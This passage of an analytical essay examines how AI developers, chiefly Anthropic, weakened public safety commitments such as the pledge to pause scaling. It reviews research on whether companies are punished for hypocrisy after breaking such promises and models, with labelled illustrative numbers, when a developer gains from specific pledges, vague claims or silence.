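Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of these frameworks. Its best-known promise, made in the first version in September 2023, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe.

The company weakened that promise more than once. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic changed what it would do if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately. It would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", if necessary with temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu classes this change as silent. The changelog was worse than silent, because Anthropic used it to assure readers that it was maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented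 adequate safeguards". Anthropic did keep one firm commitment to pause. If a model in training turned out to be as capable as one that needed the next level of security, the company would stop training it until that security was in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals did. It also removed the remaining rule on pausing training and a promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if Anthropic could not secure them.

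Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the old commitment with two lists. The first gives the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors, and the second gives the measures the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that could help a moderately resourced team of experts create a new biological weapon, for example, the industry list calls for a strong argument that such a team would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Under its own list, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and share policy recommendations with governments.

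In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it is about to have a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then hold back development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes it has lost its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic will delay until it can match them. If even one rival has a comparable model and has not contained the risk, neither condition holds, and the appendix does not require Anthropic to wait.

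The old commitment also had an exception. Stelling and colleagues quote an earlier provision under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. Anthropic was bound by that policy unless it invoked the exception, whereas under version 3.0 it is bound only if one of the two situations arises. Since the company expects to face competitors that are neither far behind nor uniformly careful, this is a large change in practice as well as in wording.

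### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the revision in a post published the same day. First, its capability thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were too uncertain to make a strong case.

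Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", in which governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It argued that one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards its policy would require at higher levels. It cited RAND, an American research institute, which had concluded that its own highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

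Uncertainty about thresholds is a weak reason for dropping a promise to pause, because the old policy worked despite it, by Anthropic's account. In May 2025, the company activated its stronger safeguards as a precaution, without knowing whether the model needed them, and the cost was reasonable. The third reason is much stronger, because promising to meet a standard that nobody can meet amounts to promising to stop.

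Anthropic had been more optimistic nine months earlier, when it described its required safeguards in version 2.2 as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It may have meant only the safeguards it had already specified, since it had left the higher levels largely undefined. The company writes that it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose. An easy standard would have let it keep the promise in name only, and critics could reasonably have called that safety-washing.

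The new policy rests mainly on a further argument, that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument holds only if having Anthropic at the frontier lowers the overall risk by more than its participation in the race raises it. Anthropic is poorly placed to judge this impartially, because concluding that it should continue is also profitable. A promise to pause that lapses when rivals refuse to pause also gives them no reason to pause.

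There is little conduct to compare with Anthropic's deleted promise, as with OpenAI's old pledge to stop competing with a safer rival. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer stops and others continue, "has not yet arisen", and it replaced the promise before anyone could test it.

Anthropic also now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, how they might cause harm and which protections are in place. Outside experts will review the reports in some circumstances. The company has also published a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. Anthropic thus dropped a promise while saying more about its safety work, as OpenAI did on its tax form for 2024.

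### Explaining a change and listing it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has the fullest public explanation of any developer's revision. Stelling and colleagues cite it as proof that a company can explain a weakened commitment openly. But Zhu found that, on a strict reading, the explanation did not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes, and that it gave no hint of 27 of them. Anthropic argued at length for the change that critics were certain to notice but left out many that they might have missed.

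One of the 27 was a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards in future. In version 2.2, its only entry was the ability to automate or greatly enhance sophisticated cyberattacks, which Anthropic promised to keep assessing. Version 3.0 has no such list, and its table of dangerous capabilities has no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, without telling readers of the policy where to find them. That document has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the hosting site, so nobody can check the changelog against the texts.

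The policy's changelog, where Anthropic promises to record differences between versions, describes version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the post. Anthropic has published redlines for the four revisions since then. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and still includes the industry recommendations and the appendix on competitors.

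### Has practice changed with the text?

A weaker document does not prove weaker safety work. Stelling and colleagues, who did their study at SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, point out that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes. A company could equally weaken its processes while publishing more detail. The researchers scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure what the companies wrote down, so a careful developer whose document lacked detail would score badly.

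The rankings change when assessors look beyond the text of the safety policies. SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments. The AI Safety Index, which also considers other evidence of safety work, puts Google DeepMind ahead. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for tighter limits on AI development, so it is hardly neutral. But AI Lab Watch, another group that rates developers, also placed Google DeepMind well above Meta.

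Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a developer to legal liability, but they think developers should publish them anyway because that exposure is part of what makes the documents useful. A developer's lawyers might instead recommend vaguer wording while its engineers carried on as before. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The councils may have kept meeting, but outsiders who want to check no longer have names to ask about.

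In xAI's case, some evidence suggests that practice changed as well as wording. The company's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. It published no model card, the public summary of test results, with the release, although it had committed to share such results. In August, it published the final framework without the thresholds. It also dropped a commitment to have outside specialists test its safeguards, and changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "may notify". xAI could argue that a draft binds nobody, but it removed the thresholds after its own model had exceeded them, and it gave no reason for the changes.

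## Is a company that promised safety punished harder when something goes wrong?

In experiments, people usually judge a wrongdoer more harshly if he had spoken out against the same behaviour. The evidence on companies is more mixed, since investors have punished firms with good reputations more than other firms after some scandals and less after others. For AI developers, there are opinion polls and critics' complaints, but apparently no experiments.

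### Why people dislike hypocrites

People might dislike a hypocrite because his words don't match his conduct, because he may lack self-control, or because he knows that what he is doing is wrong. But Jordan and colleagues thought the main reason was that his moral claims falsely signal that he behaves well.

In the first study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 people read four stories, about an athlete taking performance-enhancing drugs, a student cheating on a chemistry exam, an employee missing a team deadline and a hiking-club member having an affair. In each story, either the character participants would later rate or somebody else condemned the behaviour. Some participants also learned how the character they would rate behaved in private. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour,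 but only if they knew nothing about his own conduct. They were using his words as a substitute for evidence, much as customers who can't inspect an AI model have to rely on what its developer says about it.

In the study comparing hypocrites with liars, participants judged illegal music downloaders who condemned downloading more harshly than those who denied doing it. In the next study, participants rated "honest hypocrites", who admitted to the behaviour they condemned, no worse than people who did the same thing and never criticised anyone. In the last study, participants did not forgive a hypocrite who confessed to a different, equally serious offence. If people judge companies the same way, a developer that had skipped promised tests would have to disclose that lapse to avoid the penalty for hypocrisy, and admitting to something else, such as a privacy breach, wouldn't help.

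The preprint *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* (Niella, Navajas and Deroy, 2025) tested the hypocrisy penalty more directly. It compared people who had preached about the climate with people who had said nothing, and kept the harmful act the same. In one story, Sofia drives her car every day. Half the participants also read that she had told her colleagues how important it was to switch to bicycles.

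Their larger study showed 706 participants mock social media posts about American politicians. On average, participants rated the acceptability of the harmful acts at 3.49 when the politician had said nothing about the environment and 2.83 when he had advocated protecting it, a meaningful gap of about half a standard deviation. The penalty was smaller among people who strongly supported climate policies, though the researchers had considered that supporters might be harsher because hypocrites discredit their cause.

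Participants also divided an imaginary $100 among an environmental charity, a group that denies climate change and a neutral charity. Reading about a hypocritical politician didn't change how they divided it. This shows that disapproval doesn't always affect what people do with money, but it isn't evidence that hypocrites avoid financial loss, because participants couldn't withhold money from the politician.

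### When the hypocrite is a company

In Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), *Corporate hypocrisy*, consumers received a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report that it had behaved otherwise. They thought the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the bad behaviour than after it, though the statement could backfire in either case. This fits the false-signalling account, because a statement that comes first creates a good impression that later news undoes.

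Frontier safety frameworks are always in the riskier position because they state in advance what a developer will do. A developer that announces new tests after an accident makes its claim when everyone already knows about the failure. Wagner and his co-authors also found that companies could reduce the damage by preparing their audience for criticism, whether the claim or the failure came first. As with the honest hypocrites, a warning seems to work because it leaves people with less of a false impression.

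Wagner, Korschun and Troebs argue in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy* that either deceptive practices or mere inconsistency can make a company look hypocritical. So a developer that sincerely promised to test every model and then ran out of time might still suffer for looking hypocritical.

A good reputation may not protect a company much either. *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* covers six studies of what people post when news reports contradict a company's account of its social responsibility. Readers saw hypocrisy both in poor results and in reports of ulterior motives, and highly credible firms were more exposed to the backlash, contrary to the idea of reputational insurance.

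### When a good record softens the blow

Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, sums up the case for reputational insurance as "good deeds earn chits". A company that gives to charity builds up moral capital, which people take into account when they interpret bad news about it.

Minor and Morgan (2011), in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, use Mattel's 2007 recall of toys containing lead paint to explain how corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning a company's social and environmental work, can protect it when something goes wrong. Investors had to decide whether Mattel had neglected to supervise its Chinese suppliers or had made an honest mistake that could happen to a careful firm. If they blamed bad management, they would expect more recalls and the share price would fall further. A record of responsible conduct makes an honest mistake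 more believable, and regulators with limited staff may also pursue such a firm less hard.

Minor and Morgan compared product recalls by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, with ratings of each company's good works and of the harm it did. The recalls ran from 1991 to 2006, at about 15 a year. Share prices fell significantly less when the recalling company had a good record, and companies that did well on both ratings lost almost nothing. Companies that did good works but also caused harm fared worse than those that did neither, which looks much like a hypocrisy penalty. This group was the smallest of the four, so the result depends on few firms.

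The paper compares two makers of medical stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Boston Scientific and Guidant had similar ratings for good works for most of the period, but Boston Scientific usually had the worse record on harm. Its shares fell 18.9% after a recall in 2004, while Guidant's rose 3.1% after a recall in 2003. When both recalled products in 2006, Boston Scientific's shares fell 12.06% and Guidant's fell 4.9%. But Boston Scientific had been under criminal investigation since 2002, and some recalls may have been more serious than others. Minor and Morgan acknowledge that the comparison illustrates the theory but does not test it.

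These ratings describe what companies did, and only indirectly what they promised. A firm's rating went up for extra quality control and down for fighting regulators over safety. So the recall study is good evidence that a record of careful conduct protects a company, but not much evidence that promising it does.

Share prices also fall after bad news whatever the company had promised. Krüger (2012), in *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, found that investors react strongly and negatively to bad news about a firm's social responsibility. A fall after an AI accident would therefore not show that investors were punishing hypocrisy, unless the shares of a comparable developer that had promised less fell by a smaller amount after a similar accident.

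### When does each effect win?

Jordan and Sommers (2022) concluded in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?* that hypocrites sometimes suffer an extra penalty. For companies, the penalty seems to depend on whether the good reputation and the failure concern the same thing, whether the failure was a choice, and how the company worded its claim.

A good reputation often helps a company most when it has little to do with the failure. Janney and Gove (2011), in *Reputation and corporate social responsibility aberrations, trends, and hypocrisy*, studied companies caught up in the American stock-option backdating scandal. These companies had made executives' options more valuable by dating them to earlier days when the share price was low. Shares fell less at companies with a good general record on social responsibility, but fell more at those with a good reputation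 for corporate governance, the area in which backdating is a failure. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, similarly found an insurance-like benefit from social responsibility work aimed at society at large, but not from work aimed at a firm's trading partners.

Research on executive pay points the same way. Vergne, Wernicke and Brenner (2018), in *Signal Incongruence and Its Consequences*, found that the press criticised companies more for overpaying their chief executives if the companies gave to charity. *CEO hypocrisy*, a manuscript on the same question using American data from 1992 to 2007, reports that good conduct in areas less related to pay, such as diversity or the environment, could reduce the criticism. It treats charity and pay as the same moral domain because both are about whether those in charge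 are generous or greedy. On this view, an AI developer's charitable giving might reduce criticism after an accident, but its safety promises would increase it.

Flammer (2013) found the reverse for the environment. Share prices fell less after news of environmental harm if the company had done more environmental work, even though the harm and the good record were in the same area. The findings may differ because a careful company can still have a chemical spill, whereas somebody has to decide to backdate options or overpay an executive. A good record can make it more believable that a spill was an accident, but it can't do that for backdating.

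Dong (2024), in *Status cues and moral judgment*, found something similar with people. Participants favoured formally dressed wrongdoers over casually dressed ones when it was unclear whether the wrongdoing was intentional. The advantage shrank when the act was hypocritical and looked deliberate. If the same holds for AI, a reputation for care could help a developer whose model caused harm despite thorough testing, but not one that skipped tests to meet a launch date. In practice the two cases are hard to tell apart, because after an accident the developer will say it tested carefully and its critics will say it should have tested more.

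The wording of the claim matters too. SPSP's *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?* reports that people who violate a belief they had stated confidently seem more hypocritical than people who had expressed doubt, because the reversal is more surprising. That favours cautious promises. But Wagner, Lutz and Weitz found that the effect of a more abstract statement depended on whether it came before or after the bad behaviour, so vagueness isn't always protective.

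Cautious language can also do a speaker more harm than good. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, by Huppert and colleagues, reports six studies with 3,545 participants. Big Think describes one in which people judged a fictional politician from their own party who had said either that lying is never acceptable or that it sometimes is. Everyone then learned that he had lied about where his campaign donations came from. The politician who had rejected all lying seemed more hypocritical, and participants thought less of him than before, but they still considered him more moral than the flexible politician and were more willing to vote for him.

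This seems to contradict the finding that people forgive honest hypocrites. The results may differ because an honest hypocrite keeps the standard and admits to breaking it, while the flexible politician lowers the standard. An AI developer acting like the honest hypocrite would say "We test every model, and we failed to do so twice", while one acting like the flexible politician would say "It is sometimes acceptable to release a model without testing it". Customers might forgive the first developer's lapse and still dislike the second developer's position.

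### What happens when misleading carbon claims come to light

*The price of carbonwashing* examines how share prices move when a misleading claim is itself the scandal. Carbonwashing means making misleading claims about greenhouse gas emissions. The study uses controversies involving S&P 500 companies between 2010 and 2023, taken from RepRisk, a database of such incidents. For each one, the researchers estimated how the company's shares would have moved with the market and compared that with their actual movement, from two trading days before the news to two days after.

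Shares did significantly worse after controversies that received heavy media coverage, but hardly moved after those that received little. The abstract gives no percentage for the loss, so the result is better evidence of when investors react than of how much a company stands to lose. All the incidents involve companies that had disclosed something about their emissions. Without companies that had disclosed nothing for comparison, the study can't separate the effect of having made a claim from the effect of the bad publicity.

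If AI developers' investors behave the same way, broken promises will cost a company little until they are widely reported. The unannounced policy changes that Zhu counted would then cost almost nothing unless a newspaper reported them.

### Reactions to AI developers

No published experiment appears to test whether earlier safety claims make people judge an AI developer more harshly after an accident. Surveys mostly ask about AI or AI companies as a whole. Tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else* reports that only 15% of the 51,993 Americans Anthropic surveyed in late 2025 trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. That figure is too general to show whether the companies that promised the most safety have lost the most trust.

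Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers, but suggests that it "might be part of the problem" of public distrust. The article cites a Gallup poll in which nearly half of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good. If the chief executive's warnings about AI contribute to that view because people believe him, this would not be a hypocrisy penalty, which requires people to feel deceived.

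Moreno and Aaronson found gaps between what the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok say about responsible AI and what they do, according to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025). *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, lists similar contradictions, such as the one between OpenAI's professed concern for safety and its lobbying to weaken European rules. Both show that critics can use a company's safety claims against it, but neither measures whether customers left.

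The clearest reaction to a broken promise in 2026 came when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, said the company was abandoning the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The article also mentions that someone had recently used Claude to steal Mexican government data.

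We can separate the two kinds of anger by asking whether a complaint would still make sense if the company had never promised anything. The complaint about the stolen data would, because it concerns harm to the people whose information was taken, while the complaint about the "veneer" depends on Anthropic's marketing. Khlaaf also objects, independently of both, that Anthropic's policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots do now. Her criticism is therefore weak evidence that the broken promise made matters worse.

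*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many members care about AI risk, depends more heavily on broken promises. The author accuses Anthropic's leaders of breaking or quietly walking back safety commitments and misleading investors and staff. This anger comes from people who share the company's stated aims, whereas Niella and colleagues found that supporters of a cause were more lenient. One forum post is not a representative sample, though.

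The author also advises employees and potential recruits to treat Anthropic more like a normal AI company. If they did, Anthropic would lose the advantage its promises had given it, but would be no worse off than a competitor that had made none. Some of what looks like a penalty for hypocrisy may therefore be the loss of an advantage the company hadn't earned.

### An experiment that would settle it

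A controlled test could start with an invented developer, so that participants have no existing opinion of it. Researchers would randomly vary whether the company had promised outside safety testing and whether its model later caused an accident, and then ask people how much they trust it. The results might look like this, with invented scores out of 100:

| | No accident | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
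| **No safety promise** | 50 | 35 |
| **Safety promise** | 60 | 38 |

The accident lowers the silent company's score by 15 points and the score of the company that made the promise by 22, so the hypocrisy penalty is 7 points. But the company that made the promise ends up 3 points ahead, like the politician who had condemned lying. Researchers need to measure both the fall and the final score to see that the company was penalized for hypocrisy but was still better off for having made the promise.

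Four more groups would separate anger at the accident from anger at the contradiction. The first would read that the company kept its promise to test and the accident happened anyway, the second that it skipped the tests and nothing went wrong, and the third that it skipped the tests and an accident followed. The fourth would read the same story as the third, except that the company admitted before the accident that it had skipped the tests. If false signalling explains the penalty, that admission should remove most of it. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a vague promise of "responsible AI" to see whether specific commitments are riskier.

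A study would ideally recruit people who buy software for companies as well as members of the public, because the safety claims that reassure corporate customers may not reassure anyone else. Participants should also make a choice with money at stake, such as which developer's service to use for a paid task. Their opinions alone would show whether they disapprove of a hypocritical developer, but not whether they would stop buying from it.

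## When does it pay a developer to say less?

A developer that expects a hypocrisy penalty may still gain by promising safety. The promise can attract customers and staff every year, but the penalty comes only if there is an accident. Whether the promise is worth making depends on how likely an accident is and what else the developer could say.

### The benefit and the risk

Suppose a safety claim brings a developer a benefit of b a year. Falchi and colleagues describe the benefits companies give up by keeping quiet about their environmental work, and most of these have an equivalent in AI. If a developer makes the claim, some customers will pay more, job applicants may prefer the company, and regulators may treat it more gently or listen to it when they write new rules.

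Each year there is also a probability p that one of the developer's systems causes a serious accident. Much of the resulting loss would fall on the developer whatever it had said, so that part drops out of the comparison. The claim changes the rest of the loss in three ways:

- It adds the hypocrisy penalty, H.
- It adds an expected legal cost, L, because people may sue over a promise that proved untrue. L is an average that includes accidents after which nobody sues.
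- It saves an amount I if the developer's reputation softens the reaction (reputational insurance).

An accident therefore costs the developer H − I + L more than if it had said nothing. Multiplying by p gives the expected cost per year, so the claim pays if

b > p(H − I + L)

If I is larger than H and L together, the claim pays however likely an accident is.

### A specific pledge, a vague claim and silence

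A developer might pledge that outside experts will test every model before release, or it might say only that it develops AI responsibly. The table compares the two statements using invented numbers, which could stand for millions of dollars.

| | Specific pledge | Vague claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit, b | 10 | 6 |
| Hypocrisy penalty, H | 60 | 30 |
| Reputational insurance, I | 20 | 10 |
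| Expected legal cost, L | 100 | 0 |
| Extra loss after an accident, H − I + L | 140 | 20 |
| Beats silence if p is below | 7.1% | 30% |

The specific pledge brings in more business because customers can rely on it, but it also gives critics and lawyers a sentence to compare with what happened. These are assumptions. Nobody has measured H for an AI developer, and research on companies suggests that vague statements are not always safer.

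The specific pledge beats silence if the yearly chance of an accident is below 10 ÷ 140, or about 7.1%. But the developer could also make the vague claim. The pledge is worth 10 − 140p a year and the vague claim 6 − 20p, so the pledge is better only if p is below 4 ÷ 120, or about 3.3%. The value of each option at four levels of risk is:

| Chance of an accident in a year | Specific pledge | Vague claim | Silence |
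|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 10% | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| 35% | −39 | −1 | 0 |

Silence is the best choice only if the developer expects an accident more often than about once every three years. When accidents are less likely than that, vague language still earns a little at very little risk, so a developer that worries about its promises will usually make them vaguer rather than say nothing. This depends on the public giving some credit for vague words. If the vague claim brought in 1 a year instead of 6, silence would be better once the yearly risk of an accident passed 5%.

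According to *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026), economists' older models of disclosure allowed a company only to publish information or withhold it, while newer ones also allow managers to use ambiguous language. The paper adds that companies seldom make explicitly false statements because these carry more legal risk.

### Taking back a pledge

A developer that has already made the specific pledge may get bad publicity for withdrawing it. Suppose this lowers its payoff by 5. Replacing the pledge with the vague claim is then worthwhile only if 120p is greater than 4 + 5, which means the risk p must be above 7.5%. If the risk is between 3.3% and 7.5%, the developer keeps a pledge that it would not make if it were starting today. Two developers facing the same risk could therefore have different policies because one wrote its policy earlier.

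The loss of 5 happens only once, though, while the savings recur. A developer that looks five years ahead would spread the loss out as 1 a year and swap at about 4.2%. It could also try to avoid the publicity by leaving the change out of its changelog, which would bring the threshold back towards 3.3% if nobody noticed.

With these numbers, lawsuits matter much more than hypocrisy. If L were zero, the specific pledge would be the better choice up to a risk of 20%. If H were zero for both claims and L stayed at 100, the threshold would rise only from 3.3% to 4.4%. Other numbers could reverse this. In either case, a developer that feared only lawsuits might make the same edit as one that feared only looking hypocritical.

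### Which companies go quiet when critics threaten to expose them

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) presents a fuller model of how companies respond to the threat of exposure. It starts from the example of two oil companies. BP publicised its efforts on global warming, and activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave it a mock award for greenwashing. Exxon, which was openly and loudly sceptical about climate change, attracted less attention.

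In their model, a company has two projects, each of which turns out well or badly for the environment. When the manager reports to investors, he may or may not know how each turned out. He can withhold a result but can't lie about it. If he announces a success without reporting on both projects, activists investigate, and they punish the company if they catch it hiding a failure. They don't punish failure itself or silence.

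The threat matters only when the manager knows of one success and one failure. He can report both, report only the success (which is greenwashing) or report neither. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the company and a failure 0. Investors think each project has an 80% chance of success and a 50% chance that the manager already knows the result. The company is then worth:

- 1 if the manager reports both results.
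- About 1.67 if he reports only the success and there is no penalty.
- At most 0.8 if he reports only the success and the expected penalty is 1.
- About 1.27 if he says nothing and investors expect companies in his position to do the same.

Investors value this company highly even when the manager says nothing, because they expect good results and think the manager probably doesn't know them yet. The penalty therefore stops the greenwashing, but it also leads the manager to stay silent about a real success, so investors don't learn of it.

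Lyon and Maxwell call such companies "uninformed greens", meaning that outsiders expect them to do well but they know little about their own results. "Informed browns" have worse prospects and better information, and the same threat makes them disclose more. If the company above had a 90% chance of knowing each result, saying nothing would be worth only about 0.9, because investors would suspect it of hiding something, and the manager would report both results. In general, once the expected penalty is at least as large as the gap in value between a success and a failure, a company with mixed results goes silent if

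chance of success > 1 ÷ (2 − chance of knowing the result)

The cut-off is 67% if the manager has a 50% chance of knowing and 91% if he has a 90% chance. With smaller penalties, some companies between the two extremes still greenwash.

An AI developer would be an uninformed green if people expected it to be careful but it couldn't yet measure how dangerous its systems were. Better measurement would make its silence harder to excuse. For the same reason, Lyon and Maxwell think governments should encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, procedures for tracking a company's environmental impact. In their model, companies gain nothing by adopting these systems voluntarily.

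The model explains only some kinds of silence. In the model, a manager who knows only of successes always announces them, so a developer with a spotless testing record would have no reason to hide it. It also covers checkable reports of results, whereas many safety claims are promises about the future. Much of the evidence that Lyon and Maxwell cite concerns companies that started saying more. For example, after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues. For companies that say less, the paper relies mostly on interviews in which managers worried about seeming self-serving.

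### The case against staying quiet

In the first calculation, a developer loses nothing by staying silent, but two economists showed in 1981 why it might lose a lot. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". So his best choice is to give the exact number.

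Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can be as vague as he likes but cannot lie. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything that matters to them. Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the best product discloses to stand out from the rest, then the seller with the second-best product has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent.

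If customers treated AI developers this way, neither silence nor vagueness would help. Customers would assume that "we develop AI responsibly" came from the least responsible developer that could truthfully say it. If silence cost 8 a year in lost business, the specific pledge would beat silence up to a risk of about 12.9%, instead of 7.1%. But if customers still gave credit for the vague claim, developers would prefer it to the pledge above a risk of 3.3%, so suspicion of silence alone would only produce more vague claims. The pledge would be the best choice all the way to 12.9% only if customers treated vague claims the same as silence.

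### Why unravelling is unlikely in AI safety

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling and notes that many markets don't meet them. AI safety violates several of them.

The most important requirement is that buyers can check what the seller says. Grossman's example of a claim that fails this test is a doctor's statement that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", since nobody can say exactly what "best" means. "Responsible AI" is also too vague to check. A pledge of outside testing is easier to check, but customers usually can't see how long the testers had or what they were allowed to examine. A careful developer then can't prove that it is careful, and a careless one can make the same claim.

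Unravelling also requires sellers to know the quality of what they sell, and AI developers often don't. Anthropic, for example, found its tests too weak to show whether some of its models were dangerous. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling fails when the audience is unsure what the speaker knows. If a developer publishes no results on cyberattacks, outsiders can't tell whether the results were bad, the tests were inconclusive or nobody ran them. Forcing developers to publish everything might not fix this. Dranove and Jin warn that a drug company required to disclose every finding about side effects might run fewer studies, and an AI developer could likewise run fewer tests.

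Silence hurts a seller only if buyers notice it and draw the right conclusion. Dranove and Jin mention that restaurants usually didn't post their hygiene reports until regulators made them, and that patients may go on believing their hospital is above average when it publishes no scores. Someone using a chatbot to write emails is probably no more likely than these diners and patients to notice an omission and wonder why the developer dropped a sentence about testing.

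Disclosure can also damage a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. A developer that published frank evidence about dangerous capabilities might make customers more afraid of AI in general, even if its own systems were the safest.

Publishing good results this year also creates an expectation that the developer will publish next year's. Dranove and Jin describe sellers who stay quiet because their quality might be lower when they next have to report it. An AI developer seems particularly likely to have this concern, because its next model will probably be more capable and may be harder to make safe.

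Grossman suggests that when buyers can't verify quality, a seller can offer a warranty on something they can observe. Car buyers, for example, can see whether a car breaks down even if they can't easily judge how well it is built. With a full warranty they don't need to know the quality, and they have reason to distrust a seller who offers less. An AI developer could promise to compensate customers if its system leaked their data. If the payment were 100, the warranty would cost a developer with a 1% annual risk of a leak about 1 a year, and one with a 10% risk about 10.

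Such a warranty would cover only some of the harm. Grossman's proof assumes that customers can't affect the chance of a breakdown, but people can misuse an AI system. After a major cyberattack or a biological attack, most of the victims might not be customers, and the damage could be more than the developer could pay for.

### Rivals, paying customers and more capable systems

If a developer's rivals make only vague claims, a specific pledge may stand out more. If this raised the pledge's benefit from 10 to 16, it would beat the vague claim up to a risk of 8.3%. But if customers never compare developers' policies, the pledge may bring little more benefit than the vague claim. At a benefit of 7, it would be the better choice only below a risk of 0.8%. Dranove and Jin also describe theoretical work in which two competitors both keep quiet, even though disclosure is free, because letting customers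 compare them would intensify price competition.

Withdrawing a pledge may also bring less bad publicity once other developers have withdrawn theirs, because it is less newsworthy. If the harm from that publicity were 2 instead of 5, a developer would swap at 5% instead of 7.5%. The first withdrawal could therefore make others more likely, even if nobody's view of the risk had changed.

Customers and employees who value safety can prevent this, but only if they reward specific pledges more than vague ones. If demand for safe AI raised the benefit of both by 12, the threshold between them would stay at 3.3%. If it raised only the benefit of the specific pledge, the threshold would rise to 13.3%. The developer's own staff and corporate customers are the most likely to make that distinction, because staff can see whether the tests happen and corporate customers can write the pledge into a contract.

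More capable systems probably raise p, since a system that can carry out a cyberattack can cause accidents that a weaker one can't. Suppose a developer's risk starts at 1% and doubles with each generation of models. At 1% and 2%, the specific pledge is the best choice. At 4%, a new developer would choose the vague claim, and at 8% an established one would withdraw its pledge despite the bad publicity. These choices would change even if the developer's values and the public's dislike of hypocrites stayed the same. More capable systems could also make each accident worse, which would increase H and L and make developers switch sooner.

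This assumes that an accident is equally likely whatever the developer says. A pledge that makes the company run tests it would otherwise skip might prevent some accidents, and the comparison must then include the loss from the accident itself, which cancels out when the risk is the same either way. Suppose an accident costs 300 regardless of any claims, and the pledge lowers the risk from 6% to 4%. The specific pledge is then worth 10 − 4% of 440, or −7.6 a year, and the vague claim is worth 6 − 6% of 320, or −13.2. The developer should keep its pledge, even though the simpler calculation favours vagueness at a 4% risk.

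## Have firms in other industries gone quiet for this reason?

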